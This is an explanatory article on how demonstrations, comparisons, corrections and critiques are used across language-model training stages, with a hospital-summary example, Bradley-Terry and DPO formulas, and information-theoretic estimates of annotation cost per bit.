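# Sequencing demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and critiques across a training pipeline

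## The four kinds of feedback and the training stages that use them

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give a system about how they want it to behave. A person can show the system what to do, choose the better of two outputs, correct a wrong output, or explain in words what is wrong with it. Developers of language models and robots use all four kinds, in different amounts and at different points in training.

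A team may have only two hundred hours of a specialist's time, so it has to decide what kinds of feedback to ask for and when. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studies this problem for language models, asking how to divide a fixed annotation budget between written demonstrations and comparisons of answers when there is no labelled data at the start. Many teams follow the rule of thumb of collecting demonstrations first and comparisons later. There are good arguments for this rule and some clear exceptions, and both depend on what each kind of feedback consists of and which part of training can use it.

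### One letter, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise medical letters for family doctors. A cardiologist writes that a patient came in with an irregular heartbeat, that the ward doubled the dose of a heart drug, and that the family doctor should repeat a kidney test in two weeks. The model has to summarise this in three sentences. Its teacher is an experienced doctor.

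For a demonstration, the doctor reads the letter and writes the summary herself, producing a pair made up of the letter and her summary. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration as optimal behaviour that the teacher supplies without reference to anything the learner did. A team can therefore collect demonstrations before it has a working model. In robotics, a person gives a demonstration by steering the arm through the whole task.

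For a comparison, the model writes two summaries and the doctor picks one. Suppose the first is fluent but omits the kidney test, and she picks the second, which is clumsy but complete. The record holds the letter, the winner and the loser, but not her reason. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, each label carries little information, and a system that learns from such labels can credit the wrong feature. If the summaries the doctor picks also happen to be longer, the model may simply learn to write longer summaries.

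For a correction, the doctor adds the missing sentence about the kidney test to the model's draft and leaves the rest alone. The team can then use the edited text as a demonstration, or treat the two versions as a comparison that the edited text won. Corrections to robots are harder to interpret, because a person who pushes a moving arm changes its position at one moment and the learner has to work out what that implies for the rest of the path. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a method that chooses the path closest to the original one that still passes through the new point. A teacher can also take over the controls while the robot is acting. The survey calls this an intervention and distinguishes it from a correction after the fact, because after a takeover nobody knows exactly what the robot would have done next. Here "correction" covers both.

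For a critique, the doctor writes something like "The dose is right, but you left out the kidney test, and that is the one thing I have to act on." This feedback contains the reason that the comparison lacked. Standard training methods can't use a written critique directly, however, so it has to be converted into another kind of data. The two projects described here converted critiques into corrections. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model received the original input, its first output and the critique, and produced several revised outputs. A scoring function chose the revision that best took the critique into account, and a model was then fine-tuned on the chosen revisions. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset from more than 7,000 annotators, one group of people wrote feedback on answers and a separate group edited the answers to match.

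Papers use these names inconsistently. In the survey, a "critique" is a verdict of good or bad on a single output, and comments in words are classed as "natural language". The "descriptive feedback" that Metz and colleagues study is a score, without text, for a group of similar situations and actions.

### From pretraining to preference tuning

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. No teacher takes part. The model learns grammar, facts and some medicine, but it isn't particularly likely to answer a letter with a three-sentence summary.

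Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations to supply that inclination. Training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the letter, $y$ is the doctor's summary, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of such pairs. The policy $\pi$ is the model, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it would produce this summary for this letter, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. The loss is small when the model gives the doctor's summary a high probability. This is in effect more pretraining, on a small set of carefully chosen texts.

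Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that this loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. In the hospital's case, it treats a wrong dose and an unusual phrase alike, as departures from the doctor's text. The loss also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including careless ones.

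Comparisons give a way to express that one departure is worse than another. To learn from them, researchers assume that the teacher has a reward function $r(x,y)$ in her head, a score for how good summary $y$ is for letter $x$, and that she usually picks the higher score. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

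The left side is the probability that she prefers summary $y_1$ to summary $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, she picks each summary half the time. If $y_1$ scores one point higher, she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores three points higher, she picks it 95 per cent of the time. Some authors multiply the rewards by a rationality coefficient, β, to account for differences in teachers' reliability.

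The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to the score of every summary of a letter would change none of the predicted choices, so we cannot learn from comparisons alone whether both summaries are excellent or both are useless.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single number, and then train it to make the teacher's recorded choices as probable as possible. It can also learn from feedback other than comparisons. Metz and colleagues used the same kind of loss for corrections, as pairs in which the corrected version is preferred, and for demonstrations, as pairs in which the demonstration is preferred to random behaviour. Their teachers were simulated, but the method shows that no kind of feedback has to belong to one stage of training.

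The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards what scored well. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty, $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (This β is unrelated to the rationality coefficient, which is also written β.) Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd texts that the reward model scores incorrectly.

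Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the total is one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy,

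$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every summary of a given letter, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the language model directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \quad \text{where} \quad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

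In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the summary the doctor chose, $y_l$ is the one she rejected, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. The term $h_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable summary $y$ has become since training began. The loss falls as $h_\theta(y_w)$ increases relative to $h_\theta(y_l)$, and a pair that the model still ranks incorrectly has a larger effect on the parameters than one it already ranks correctly.

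Both preference-tuning methods, PPO and DPO, start from a reference model and measure progress against it, so its quality matters. Where no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making one by first training on the chosen answers alone. This is in effect a short demonstration stage that uses the chosen answers in place of purpose-written demonstrations.

### How the usual order arose

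The modern line of work began with comparisons rather than demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to teach behaviour that people can recognise but may be unable to perform, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, which took three to five seconds per pair on average. Each experiment with human teachers used between half an hour and five hours of this work.

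A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, identified two problems with using comparisons alone. A learner that starts by acting at random seldom reaches the interesting parts of a game, so the clips are all much alike and the teacher can convey little by choosing between them. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour. They therefore trained the policy on expert play first and collected comparisons afterwards, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In two of nine games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. But demonstrations did harm in *Enduro*, where the expert played rather badly. Most of these runs used a simulated annotator that read the true game score, so they are better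 evidence about the learner than about human teachers.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers chose the best of four outputs, and the basic procedure started from the pretrained model, without task demonstrations. Training on 5,000 choices worked well for changes of style, but 60,000 choices for summaries produced what the researchers called "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

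Stiennon and colleagues added a supervised stage before training on comparisons. The demonstrations were free because Reddit users had already written summaries of their own posts, 123,169 of which survived filtering. The team also gathered and released 64,832 comparisons. Training on comparisons took a 1.3-billion-parameter model past its demonstrators, with judges preferring its summaries to the users' own 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the users. The improvement over the smart copiers is harder to attribute to the new order of training, since the team had also moved to larger models and supervised its labellers much more closely.

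Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the recipe from summaries to instructions of every kind and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback, in three steps:

1. SFT on demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 of them from the contractors and 1,430 from customers.
2. A reward model from rankings on 33,207 prompts, 6,623 from contractors and 26,584 from customers.
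3. PPO on 31,144 customer prompts, with no human labels.

These are counts of prompts and don't directly measure labour. The team made several SFT examples from one instruction by varying the sample cases in it, so the contractors wrote fewer instructions than the first figure suggests. In the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs in total.

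Labellers liked the models better after each step, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that comparisons improve a model already trained on demonstrations. But reinforcement learning always started from the SFT model, and the team did not vary how it divided labelling effort between demonstrations and comparisons. The experiment therefore does not show how well comparisons would have worked alone, or whether 12,725 demonstration prompts were too many or too few. The recipe still became standard, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the typical pipeline in 2026, although current recipes add stages and repeat others.

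### Three questions for the hospital

A model can learn many things at once from a demonstration, such as a summary written by a doctor, but at most one from a comparison, such as the doctor's choice between two drafts.

An annotator can make several comparisons in the time it takes to write one good summary, so comparisons may be a better use of their time, even though each one provides less information.

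The survey notes that the best type of feedback may change as the learner improves. Early on, the model's two drafts may both be worthless, so an annotator's choice between them teaches it almost nothing. Later, the drafts are nearly right, and an annotator who writes a summary from scratch spends most of her time on sentences the model would have produced anyway. Human teachers seem to adjust their feedback without being told to. In an experiment reported in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one player teaching the other through written messages. The teachers tended to begin by describing what was desirable and moved to plain praise and blame as the learner's score rose. They seldom spelled out the best course of action, which was the closest thing to a demonstration that the game allowed, probably because it was hard to put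 into words.

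## How much one answer can teach

It is hard to compare how much a learner gains from a doctor's written summary and from her choice between two drafts, because they are such different kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues make them comparable by treating every piece of feedback as the teacher's choice from a set of options. The learner then works out which reward functions would have made that choice likely.

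### Feedback as a choice from a set

The model needs two things for each kind of feedback. The choice set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the options the teacher could have picked. The grounding function $\psi$ translates an option into behaviour, which is a whole text for a language model and a whole path for a robot. The translation is necessary because a reward function can score a summary but can't score a remark about a summary. The probability that the teacher picks option $c^*$ is then

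$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula. Here $r(\psi(c))$ is the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, or the average reward if it stands for several. When the rationality coefficient β is zero, the teacher picks at random, and as β grows she settles on the best option. With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the rewards multiplied by β. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming only that the teacher's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount.

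The learner begins with a probability $P(r)$ for each reward function it considers possible and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, P(r)$$

The learner raises the probability of reward functions that made the choice likely and lowers the probability of the others. It can combine different kinds of answers by multiplying their probabilities, as long as one answer does not influence another.

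The four kinds of feedback differ mainly in their choice sets:

| Feedback type | Options the teacher chose from | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every behaviour she could have produced | The one she produced |
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown to her | The one she picked |
| Correction | Every change she could have made to the learner's behaviour | The behaviour after her change |
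| Critique | Every remark she could have made | All behaviours that fit the remark, each equally likely |

Jeon and colleagues wrote the last row for language in general, and their own examples are instructions such as "Avoid the rug."

In the rug example, a robot has to cross a room without knowing how much the teacher cares about staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. Suppose the teacher never errs, so her choice scores at least as high as every other option. If she picks a path around the rug over a path across it, and both reach the goal, her answer rules out only the reward functions that favour walking on the rug. If she demonstrates the path around it, her choice also scores at least as high as the paths that graze the rug and the paths that never reach the goal, so the robot learns about the dirt and the goal too. A correction teaches the robot about the rug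 and the dirt but not the goal, because every path she could have produced by pushing the robot also reaches the goal.

The teacher never sees most of these options. This lets a demonstration teach so much, but the learner has to guess which ones she considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. For example, if the doctor wrote her summary in prose because a table never occurred to her, a learner that includes tables in the choice set will infer that she dislikes them.

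With corrections, a lot depends on this guess. If the choice set contains every possible edit, the doctor's decision to add the kidney test but leave a clumsy phrase alone shows which fault she considers worse. The narrower reading, that she prefers the edited version to the draft, discards that information. Metz and colleagues list the full range of changes as the choice set but train on the narrower reading.

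*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses both readings at once for critiques. When a user tells a robot arm to move farther from the stove, the method infers that a path farther from the stove is better than the original. It also infers that this change is better than the changes other remarks would have produced, since the user could have mentioned speed or height instead. In a study with human users, the method's subjective scores were 23.9 per cent higher than those for learning from comparisons, and it was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the second inference contributed.

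### Counting in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. Two equally likely possibilities make one bit, and eight make three. The information gain of an answer is the amount by which it can be expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. This quantity is also called the mutual information between the reward function and the answer, and there are two equivalent ways to write it:

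$$I(r; c) = H(r) - \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(r \mid c)\big] = H(c) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(c \mid r)\big]$$

The first version is the learner's uncertainty about the reward before the answer, minus its average uncertainty afterwards. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) explain the second version as the learner's uncertainty about what the teacher will say, minus any uncertainty the teacher has about her own answer. An answer teaches most when the learner can't predict it and the teacher is sure of it. In one of their examples, a household robot that knows only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second asks whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The robot can't predict the answer, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart, so the reply is random and teaches almost nothing.

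The second version also shows why a two-way comparison can't yield more than one bit. An answer with two possible values has an entropy of at most one bit, and the teacher's uncertainty can only reduce the gain. Picking the best of four outputs yields at most two bits. The contractors who ranked nine outputs for InstructGPT chose among 362,880 possible orders, so each ranking could yield up to 18.5 bits. That is about half the 36 bits that 36 independent pairwise comparisons could yield, because many of the results in a ranking follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C.

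A demonstration is chosen from a far larger set of possible answers, so it can carry much more information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the usual calculation for language models. Each token can carry up to $\log_2 V$ bits, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, while reinforcement learning may receive only a single right-or-wrong reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token summary could carry about 1,560 bits. The essay points out that reinforcement learning has been very successful, even though this calculation implies it should be extremely inefficient.

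The calculation exaggerates the difference if the aim is to find out what the teacher wants. Much of the information in a text concerns its wording, and if the learner lacks only three bits of information about the reward function, a demonstration can supply at most three, however long it is. There is some evidence that rewards carry little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the method matched full training even with very few added parameters, as the researchers had expected on information-theoretic grounds.

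### Eight possible reward functions

Suppose the hospital's developers know that the doctor wants accurate summaries, but don't know whether she wants drug doses included, whether she prefers plain English or clinical abbreviations, or whether she wants the follow-up test at the beginning or the end. These three unknowns make eight possible reward functions, each with its own best summary. If all eight are equally likely, the learner's uncertainty is three bits.

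If the doctor demonstrates flawlessly, her summary reveals all three wishes and yields three bits. If she instead compares two drafts that differ only in whether they include doses, four of the eight reward functions favour one draft and four favour the other. Her answer eliminates four of them and yields one bit. She would need three such comparisons to teach as much as she did with one summary.

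Now suppose she is in a hurry. She writes the summary that fits her wishes best only 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise writes one of the other seven, each with a probability of 10 per cent. Before she starts, every summary is equally likely as far as the learner knows, so its uncertainty about what she will write is three bits. Most of that uncertainty would remain even if it knew her wishes:

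$$I_{\text{demonstration}} = 3 - \Big(0.3 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.3} + 7 \times 0.1 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.1}\Big) = 3 - (0.52 + 2.33) \approx 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose that she picks the right draft in a comparison 85 per cent of the time:

$$I_{\text{comparison}} = 1 - \Big(0.85 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.85} + 0.15 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.15}\Big) = 1 - (0.20 + 0.41) \approx 0.39 \text{ bits}$$

The comparison now teaches about two and a half times as much as the demonstration. After the demonstration, the learner gives one reward function a probability of 30 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent, so it has ruled out almost nothing. After the comparison, no single reward function is the most likely, but four have fallen to less than 4 per cent each. The doctor would have to write the best summary about 42 per cent of the time for a demonstration to teach as much as the comparison.

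These error rates are only illustrative, but a person can easily be much better at comparing than at demonstrating. One reason is that a larger choice set contains more wrong options. If the best of eight summaries scores one point and the rest score zero, a teacher with β = 1.1 picks the best one 30 per cent of the time. If there are only two summaries, scoring one and zero, the same teacher picks the better one 75 per cent of the time.

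The pattern of errors matters too. A doctor who misses her ideal summary will probably get just one point wrong rather than choose at random among the other seven summaries. If she gets each of the three points right independently, and all three right 30 per cent of the time, the demonstration yields about 0.25 bits, which is more than the 0.15 it would yield if her errors were random but still less than the comparison yields. Neither demonstrations nor comparisons are always more informative. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) constructs a small environment in which a few settings determine which of the two is.

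A critique can fall anywhere between the two. "Leave out the doses and put the test first" settles two of the three points, so it yields two bits if the doctor means what she writes and the learner understands it. *LILO* (2025) tested a method that uses written messages to search for the option a person likes best. A single message could be more useful than 8 to 16 comparisons, and the advantage was largest at the start of the search. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such results. If the learner can work out the reward from the words, learning from them is no harder than learning from the reward alone, and it can be easier if the words also reveal something about the best action.

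### What unlimited comparisons can teach

So far the learner has needed only the doctor's favourite summary. Suppose it needs her complete ranking of the eight summaries of one letter. There are 40,320 possible orders, so identifying hers takes about 15.3 bits. A flawless demonstration still yields three bits, because it shows only which summary comes first, and a second demonstration for the same letter would repeat it. Each comparison yields at most one bit, but further comparisons can add new information, and sixteen well-chosen ones are enough to determine the full ranking.

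Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to a goal or contact with lava, and that the teacher never errs. Each answer then rules out every set of weights that contradicts it. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the region of weights still possible. They show that the complete set of comparisons leaves a strictly smaller region than either all possible demonstrations or all possible corrections.

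The proofs depend on which pairs of behaviours each kind of feedback can rank. A demonstration shows that the demonstrated path scores at least as high as any other path from the same starting state. A correction ranks two paths that share a starting state. The complete set of comparisons includes all these pairs and others, because a teacher can also compare two inferior paths or two paths that start in different places.

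The propositions include conditions to ensure that the extra pairs add new information. Comparisons can beat demonstrations only if the demonstrations leave the order of at least two inferior paths undetermined. They can beat corrections only if the task has at least two starting states and the corrections leave open some ranking across them. With only one starting state, corrections can already rank every pair, so comparisons have no advantage.

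This condition limits how far the result applies to language models. In the hospital's case the starting state is the letter, and teachers normally compare two summaries of the same letter rather than summaries of different letters. They could also rank any such pair with a correction, so the proven advantage of comparisons over corrections disappears. The advantage over demonstrations remains, because the doctor can still say which of two flawed summaries is worse.

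These results are consistent with the limit of one bit per comparison, because the propositions concern what remains uncertain after unlimited answers, not how many answers it takes to get there. Larian and colleagues also tested small budgets, from 1 to 20 randomly chosen answers of each kind, in one small grid world with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget. Comparisons slowly narrowed the gap and came close at 15 or more answers, while corrections levelled off with a much larger region remaining. Larian and colleagues describe this as a crossover between demonstrations and comparisons, but by their own measure of volume, comparisons had not overtaken demonstrations after 20 answers.

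The learner may also have no use for the extra information. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions each kind of feedback can't distinguish, even with unlimited data. They found that the remaining ambiguity is usually harmless if the learner needs only the best policy for the environment in which it was taught. For example, a learner that always produces the best summary doesn't need the doctor's ranking of the bad ones. But practical training methods can't guarantee the best policy, so they suggest that it may be wise to preserve the ranking of the other policies too. A model whose summaries all have faults can use that ranking to favor the summaries with the least serious ones.

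The order of the propositions can reverse in one important case, when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a robot can take a slow route that always works or a short one that turns out to be blocked half the time. A teacher who never errs ranks a quick delivery above a slow one, and a slow delivery above none. The robot can't choose a route from this ranking, because it doesn't show how much worse a failed delivery is, but a single demonstration of the slow route would show which one to take. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons can fall short in this way whenever results are uncertain. Larian and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by treating the demonstrated path as at least as good as every other path from the same start, which is reasonable only when results are predictable. Results are predictable in their test environments and in writing a summary, but not in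 many robot tasks.

A teacher who makes mistakes can fill this gap. Under the Boltzmann formula, she errs less often when the difference in reward is larger, so with enough repeated comparisons the learner can infer the size of the difference from her error rate. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states that if the teacher sees everything that happens, unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the total reward of every course of events up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on her errors following the formula exactly. The method also requires many answers to the same question, so it offers little help to a team with a small budget.

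More feedback can't make up for situations the teacher never encounters. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another, if the second involves differences between behaviours that never arise in the first. If none of the hospital's training letters concerns a pregnant patient, neither demonstrations nor comparisons on those letters can show how much weight the doctor gives to a warning about pregnancy.

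## What each kind of feedback costs per bit of information

In the example with eight reward functions, an error-free summary gave the learner three bits of information and an error-free comparison gave it one. But a summary takes longer to produce, so a team with a fixed budget needs to know the cost per bit, which depends on the price of an answer and how often the answer is wrong.

### Prices and times

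Raghavendra and colleagues put a human-written answer at 50 cents to 1 dollar and a human comparison at 67 cents, so they took a demonstration to cost between one and two times as much as a comparison. The evidence for these prices is thin. The first comes from a 2021 paper about Dynabench, a platform for building language benchmarks. The second comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, in which Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated it by applying Google Cloud's list price of 11 cents per 50 words to 304 words of reading. A per-word price rises with the length of the text but not with the difficulty of the judgement. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) still priced human examples at 50 cents to 1 dollar in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*.

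Other sources give quite different figures. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports paying 6.3 yuan for three annotators to label one pair, or roughly 30 US cents per judgement. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says one human preference in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt.

Specialists cost even more. *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023) hired three experts through the freelancing platform Upwork, who each assessed 150 items at 10 to 20 minutes per item. Their work cost a little over 3,700 dollars in total, or about 8 dollars per assessment and roughly 27 dollars an hour. Each assessment included a detailed questionnaire, so simply choosing between two summaries would have been cheaper.

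*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on relative times, because the same trained labellers gave both demonstrations and comparisons. They needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. A single comparison saves little time, because the labeller still has to read the passage. With reading included, it takes 4 minutes, against 6.5 for a summary. If she judges four pairs for the same passage, she reads it once and each comparison takes about 2 minutes. Wu and colleagues put comparisons at three times as fast overall. At 27 dollars an hour, a summary would cost about 2.90 dollars and a comparison between 95 cents and 1.80 dollars.

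Task times from crowdsourcing sites are less reliable. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), workers received $1.50 for a rating task that took 13.5 minutes on average, but some kept up to 25 tasks open at once, so part of that time was idle. Label counts can also mislead. Ziegler and colleagues' totals exclude quality-control questions and discarded work, both of which they paid for.

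Prices for corrections and critiques are harder to find. A correction, like a comparison, starts with reading the letter and the draft, and the remaining time depends on how much is wrong. If the doctor only has to add a sentence about the kidney test, it may take her no longer than choosing between two drafts. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes human critiques as costly and scarce, and only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs in its training data come with one.

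### Turning a noisy comparison into bits

The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. This isn't the same as being right 72.6 per cent of the time, because two people also agree when both are wrong. Suppose each pair of outputs has a right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the other. Their rate of agreement $a$ is then

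$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\big)$$

With $a = 0.726$, each annotator is right about 84 per cent of the time. If the learner assigned equal probability to both answers beforehand, the calculation used for the hurried doctor's comparison gives about 0.36 bits per label.

At 67 cents per label, this comes to 1.88 dollars per bit. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient labellers and hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent. The same calculation for that range gives:

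| Agreement | Accuracy of each annotator | Bits per label | Dollars per bit at 67 cents a label | Dollars per bit at 10 dollars a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 0.23 | 2.93 | 44 |
| 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 | 1.88 | 28 |
| 85% | 92% | 0.59 | 1.13 | 17 |

To match the cost per bit of a 67-cent comparison at the middle rate, a 50-cent demonstration has to reveal 0.27 bits about what the teacher wants, and a one-dollar demonstration 0.53. The hurried doctor's summary, at 0.15 to 0.25 bits, is below both thresholds. The flawless one, at three bits, costs at most 33 cents per bit. At these prices, the teacher's writing skill affects the cost per bit far more than the difference in price does.

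The figure of 0.36 bits assumes, among other things, that the annotators' errors are independent. If both tend to favour longer answers, they will often be wrong together, and their true accuracy is below 84 per cent. They may also disagree because they want different things. Neither is then mistaken, and each label is good evidence of what one person wants but poor evidence of what the group wants.

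The calculation also gives every pair the same error rate. If instead 45 per cent of pairs were so clear that nobody erred, and annotators guessed on the rest, they would still agree about 72.6 per cent of the time. But a label would provide 0.45 bits on average if the learner could tell the clear pairs from the unclear ones, and only 0.15 if it couldn't.

A label also costs more per bit when the learner can already predict it. If the learner is 90 per cent sure which summary is better, the label yields about 0.14 bits and the cost rises to nearly 5 dollars per bit. The cost per bit therefore rises as training proceeds, unless the team picks questions whose answers remain hard to predict.

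Bits from different labels add up only if the labels don't carry overlapping information. Three annotators who judge the same pair yield about 0.70 bits in total, but they would yield 1.07 if each judged an unrelated pair. This supports the approach of Stiennon and colleagues, who usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, even though they knew that combining several labels would make each verdict more reliable.

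Choosing among more outputs can be worth the extra reading. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four outputs, and on summaries of Reddit posts the labellers agreed with each other 46 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the other three outputs, each labeller was right about 65 per cent of the time and each choice yielded about 0.50 bits. That is more than a comparison yields but far below the maximum of two bits. In an earlier version of the project, labellers rated outputs from 1 to 10, which can yield even more information. The researchers dropped the ratings because good labellers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model's outputs changed.

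### Bits per token and bits per episode

Thinking Machines made a separate argument about how fast a model can absorb information during training. It argued that supervised training provides information in proportion to the number of tokens. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes PPO, typically gives one score per complete output (an episode), so it provides on the order of one bit per episode.

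The proof is short. Each update to the model is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction comes from the model's own output, so it contains no news about the reward function. The number, called the advantage, measures how far the score exceeded the average. All the information about the reward has to pass through it:

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

Here $G$ is the update, $R$ is the reward function and $H(\text{Adv})$ is the entropy of the advantage. If each attempt is scored only as right or wrong, this entropy is at most one bit. In one of the company's experiments, 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest set of added parameters the company tried had three million, more than enough to store those bits.

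For the largest models, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of its course. It estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on long chains of reasoning, and less than one bit per million tokens on tasks that take a model a million tokens. According to the essay, these are upper limits, and a model may learn much less.

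The ceiling also depends on the model's ability. *bits per sample* calculates this for a model that gives the right answer with probability $p$. Showing the model the answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, while telling it whether it was right provides at most the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the answer provides 10 bits and the verdict about 0.01. At a success rate of one half, each provides one bit. At 90 per cent, the verdict provides 0.47 bits and the answer 0.15. This is an argument for showing answers first and judging attempts later, whether a person or a program does the judging.

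Replies collected in *sft v rl* (2025) point out that the one-bit limit comes from giving a single yes-or-no score at the end, and that a rare success carries much more information than an ordinary one. A one-in-a-hundred success carries 6.6 bits, although the average over all attempts is small. Thinking Machines also restricts its claim to policy-gradient methods, since other algorithms could learn more from each episode.

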